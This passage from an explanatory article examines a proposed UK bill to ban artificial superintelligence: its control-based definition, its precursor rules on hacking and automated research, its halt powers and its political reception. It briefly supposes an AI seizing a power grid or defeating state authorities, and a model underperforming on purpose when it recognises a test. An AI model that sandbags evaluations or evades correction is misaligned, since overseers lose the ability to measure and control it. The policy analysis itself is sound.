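Unlike the other premises, those about gaining control and about people's inability to correct the system are part of the Bill's definition of superintelligence. A system that the authorities could reliably stop would not qualify. Someone who thinks that engineers could always retake a grid could therefore accept the definition and conclude that no system will ever meet it. The Bill would make superintelligence illegal, but it provides no evidence that anyone can build it.

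The list of authorities does not include power or water companies. An AI that could black out a city would fall under the definition only if it could also defeat or get round the police, the government or the other listed bodies. The two abilities might go together in practice, since officials rely on electricity and telecommunications, but a prosecutor would have to show that they did.

### Applying the definition before a superintelligence exists

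Lord Hunt praised the rule that limits research on human embryos to 14 days, which an official committee proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Anyone can apply that rule in advance, because it only requires counting days. No test can similarly measure whether an AI could defeat a state, and nobody could safely run a full trial. If the police seized such a system, its owners could argue that the seizure proved it was not a superintelligence, and if the police could not seize it, a prosecution would be of little use.

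The draft would therefore rely mainly on its rules on precursors, some of which people could apply now. AISI already measures how well models break into networks. The draft would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work materially improved such a skill, as judged by a relevant expert. New general-purpose models are often better at hacking than earlier ones, so this presumption could affect much of the frontier AI development in Britain. A developer could avoid a charge of recklessness by properly considering the risk and taking reasonable precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make a model much better at programming without making it better at breaking into computers.

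The rule on automated research would be harder to apply. Whether research like the work Claude leads at Anthropic would be a crime in Britain could depend on how carefully a person had approved each stage.

Ministers could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if they reasonably believed that one of the four skills was approaching a level that threatened national security. They would not have to show that the system was, or would become, a superintelligence. They would still need to judge the skill's level correctly, and a model that recognised that it was being tested might perform below its ability.

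The Bill would apply only to work that people carry out or direct in Britain, while most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. A country that fully obeyed the ban could still lose control of its power grid to a system built abroad. The draft tries to address this by requiring ministers to seek a worldwide ban. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes his proposal for a US ban.

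### Support, refusal and narrower proposals

By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's wider campaign, according to Fortune (2026). That is fewer than one in ten MPs and peers. More than 70 then signed a letter of 11 September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the Bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, has also called for restrictions and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

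The government refused to back the Bill, saying it was not the right approach. It was considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support, though MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel has argued that his would at least force ministers to confront the threat.

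The Commons was due to consider the Bill at second reading on 13 November. The Bill had not become law by 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build such AI.

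In October, however, the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. These powers could apply to foreign developers whose work Sobel's Bill would not cover, though enforcement abroad might be difficult.

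The committee, whose members come from three parties, wants Parliament to go further. It identified ten gaps in the law, including the lack of a duty to report serious incidents, a legal right for officials to examine models before release, and a power to halt a dangerous deployment. Another committee's report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrated on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

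Ministers could use the powers the business committee recommends without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. If the 2026 break-ins had happened under British law, a duty to report incidents would have covered them, and officials would not have had to wait for companies to disclose them voluntarily.
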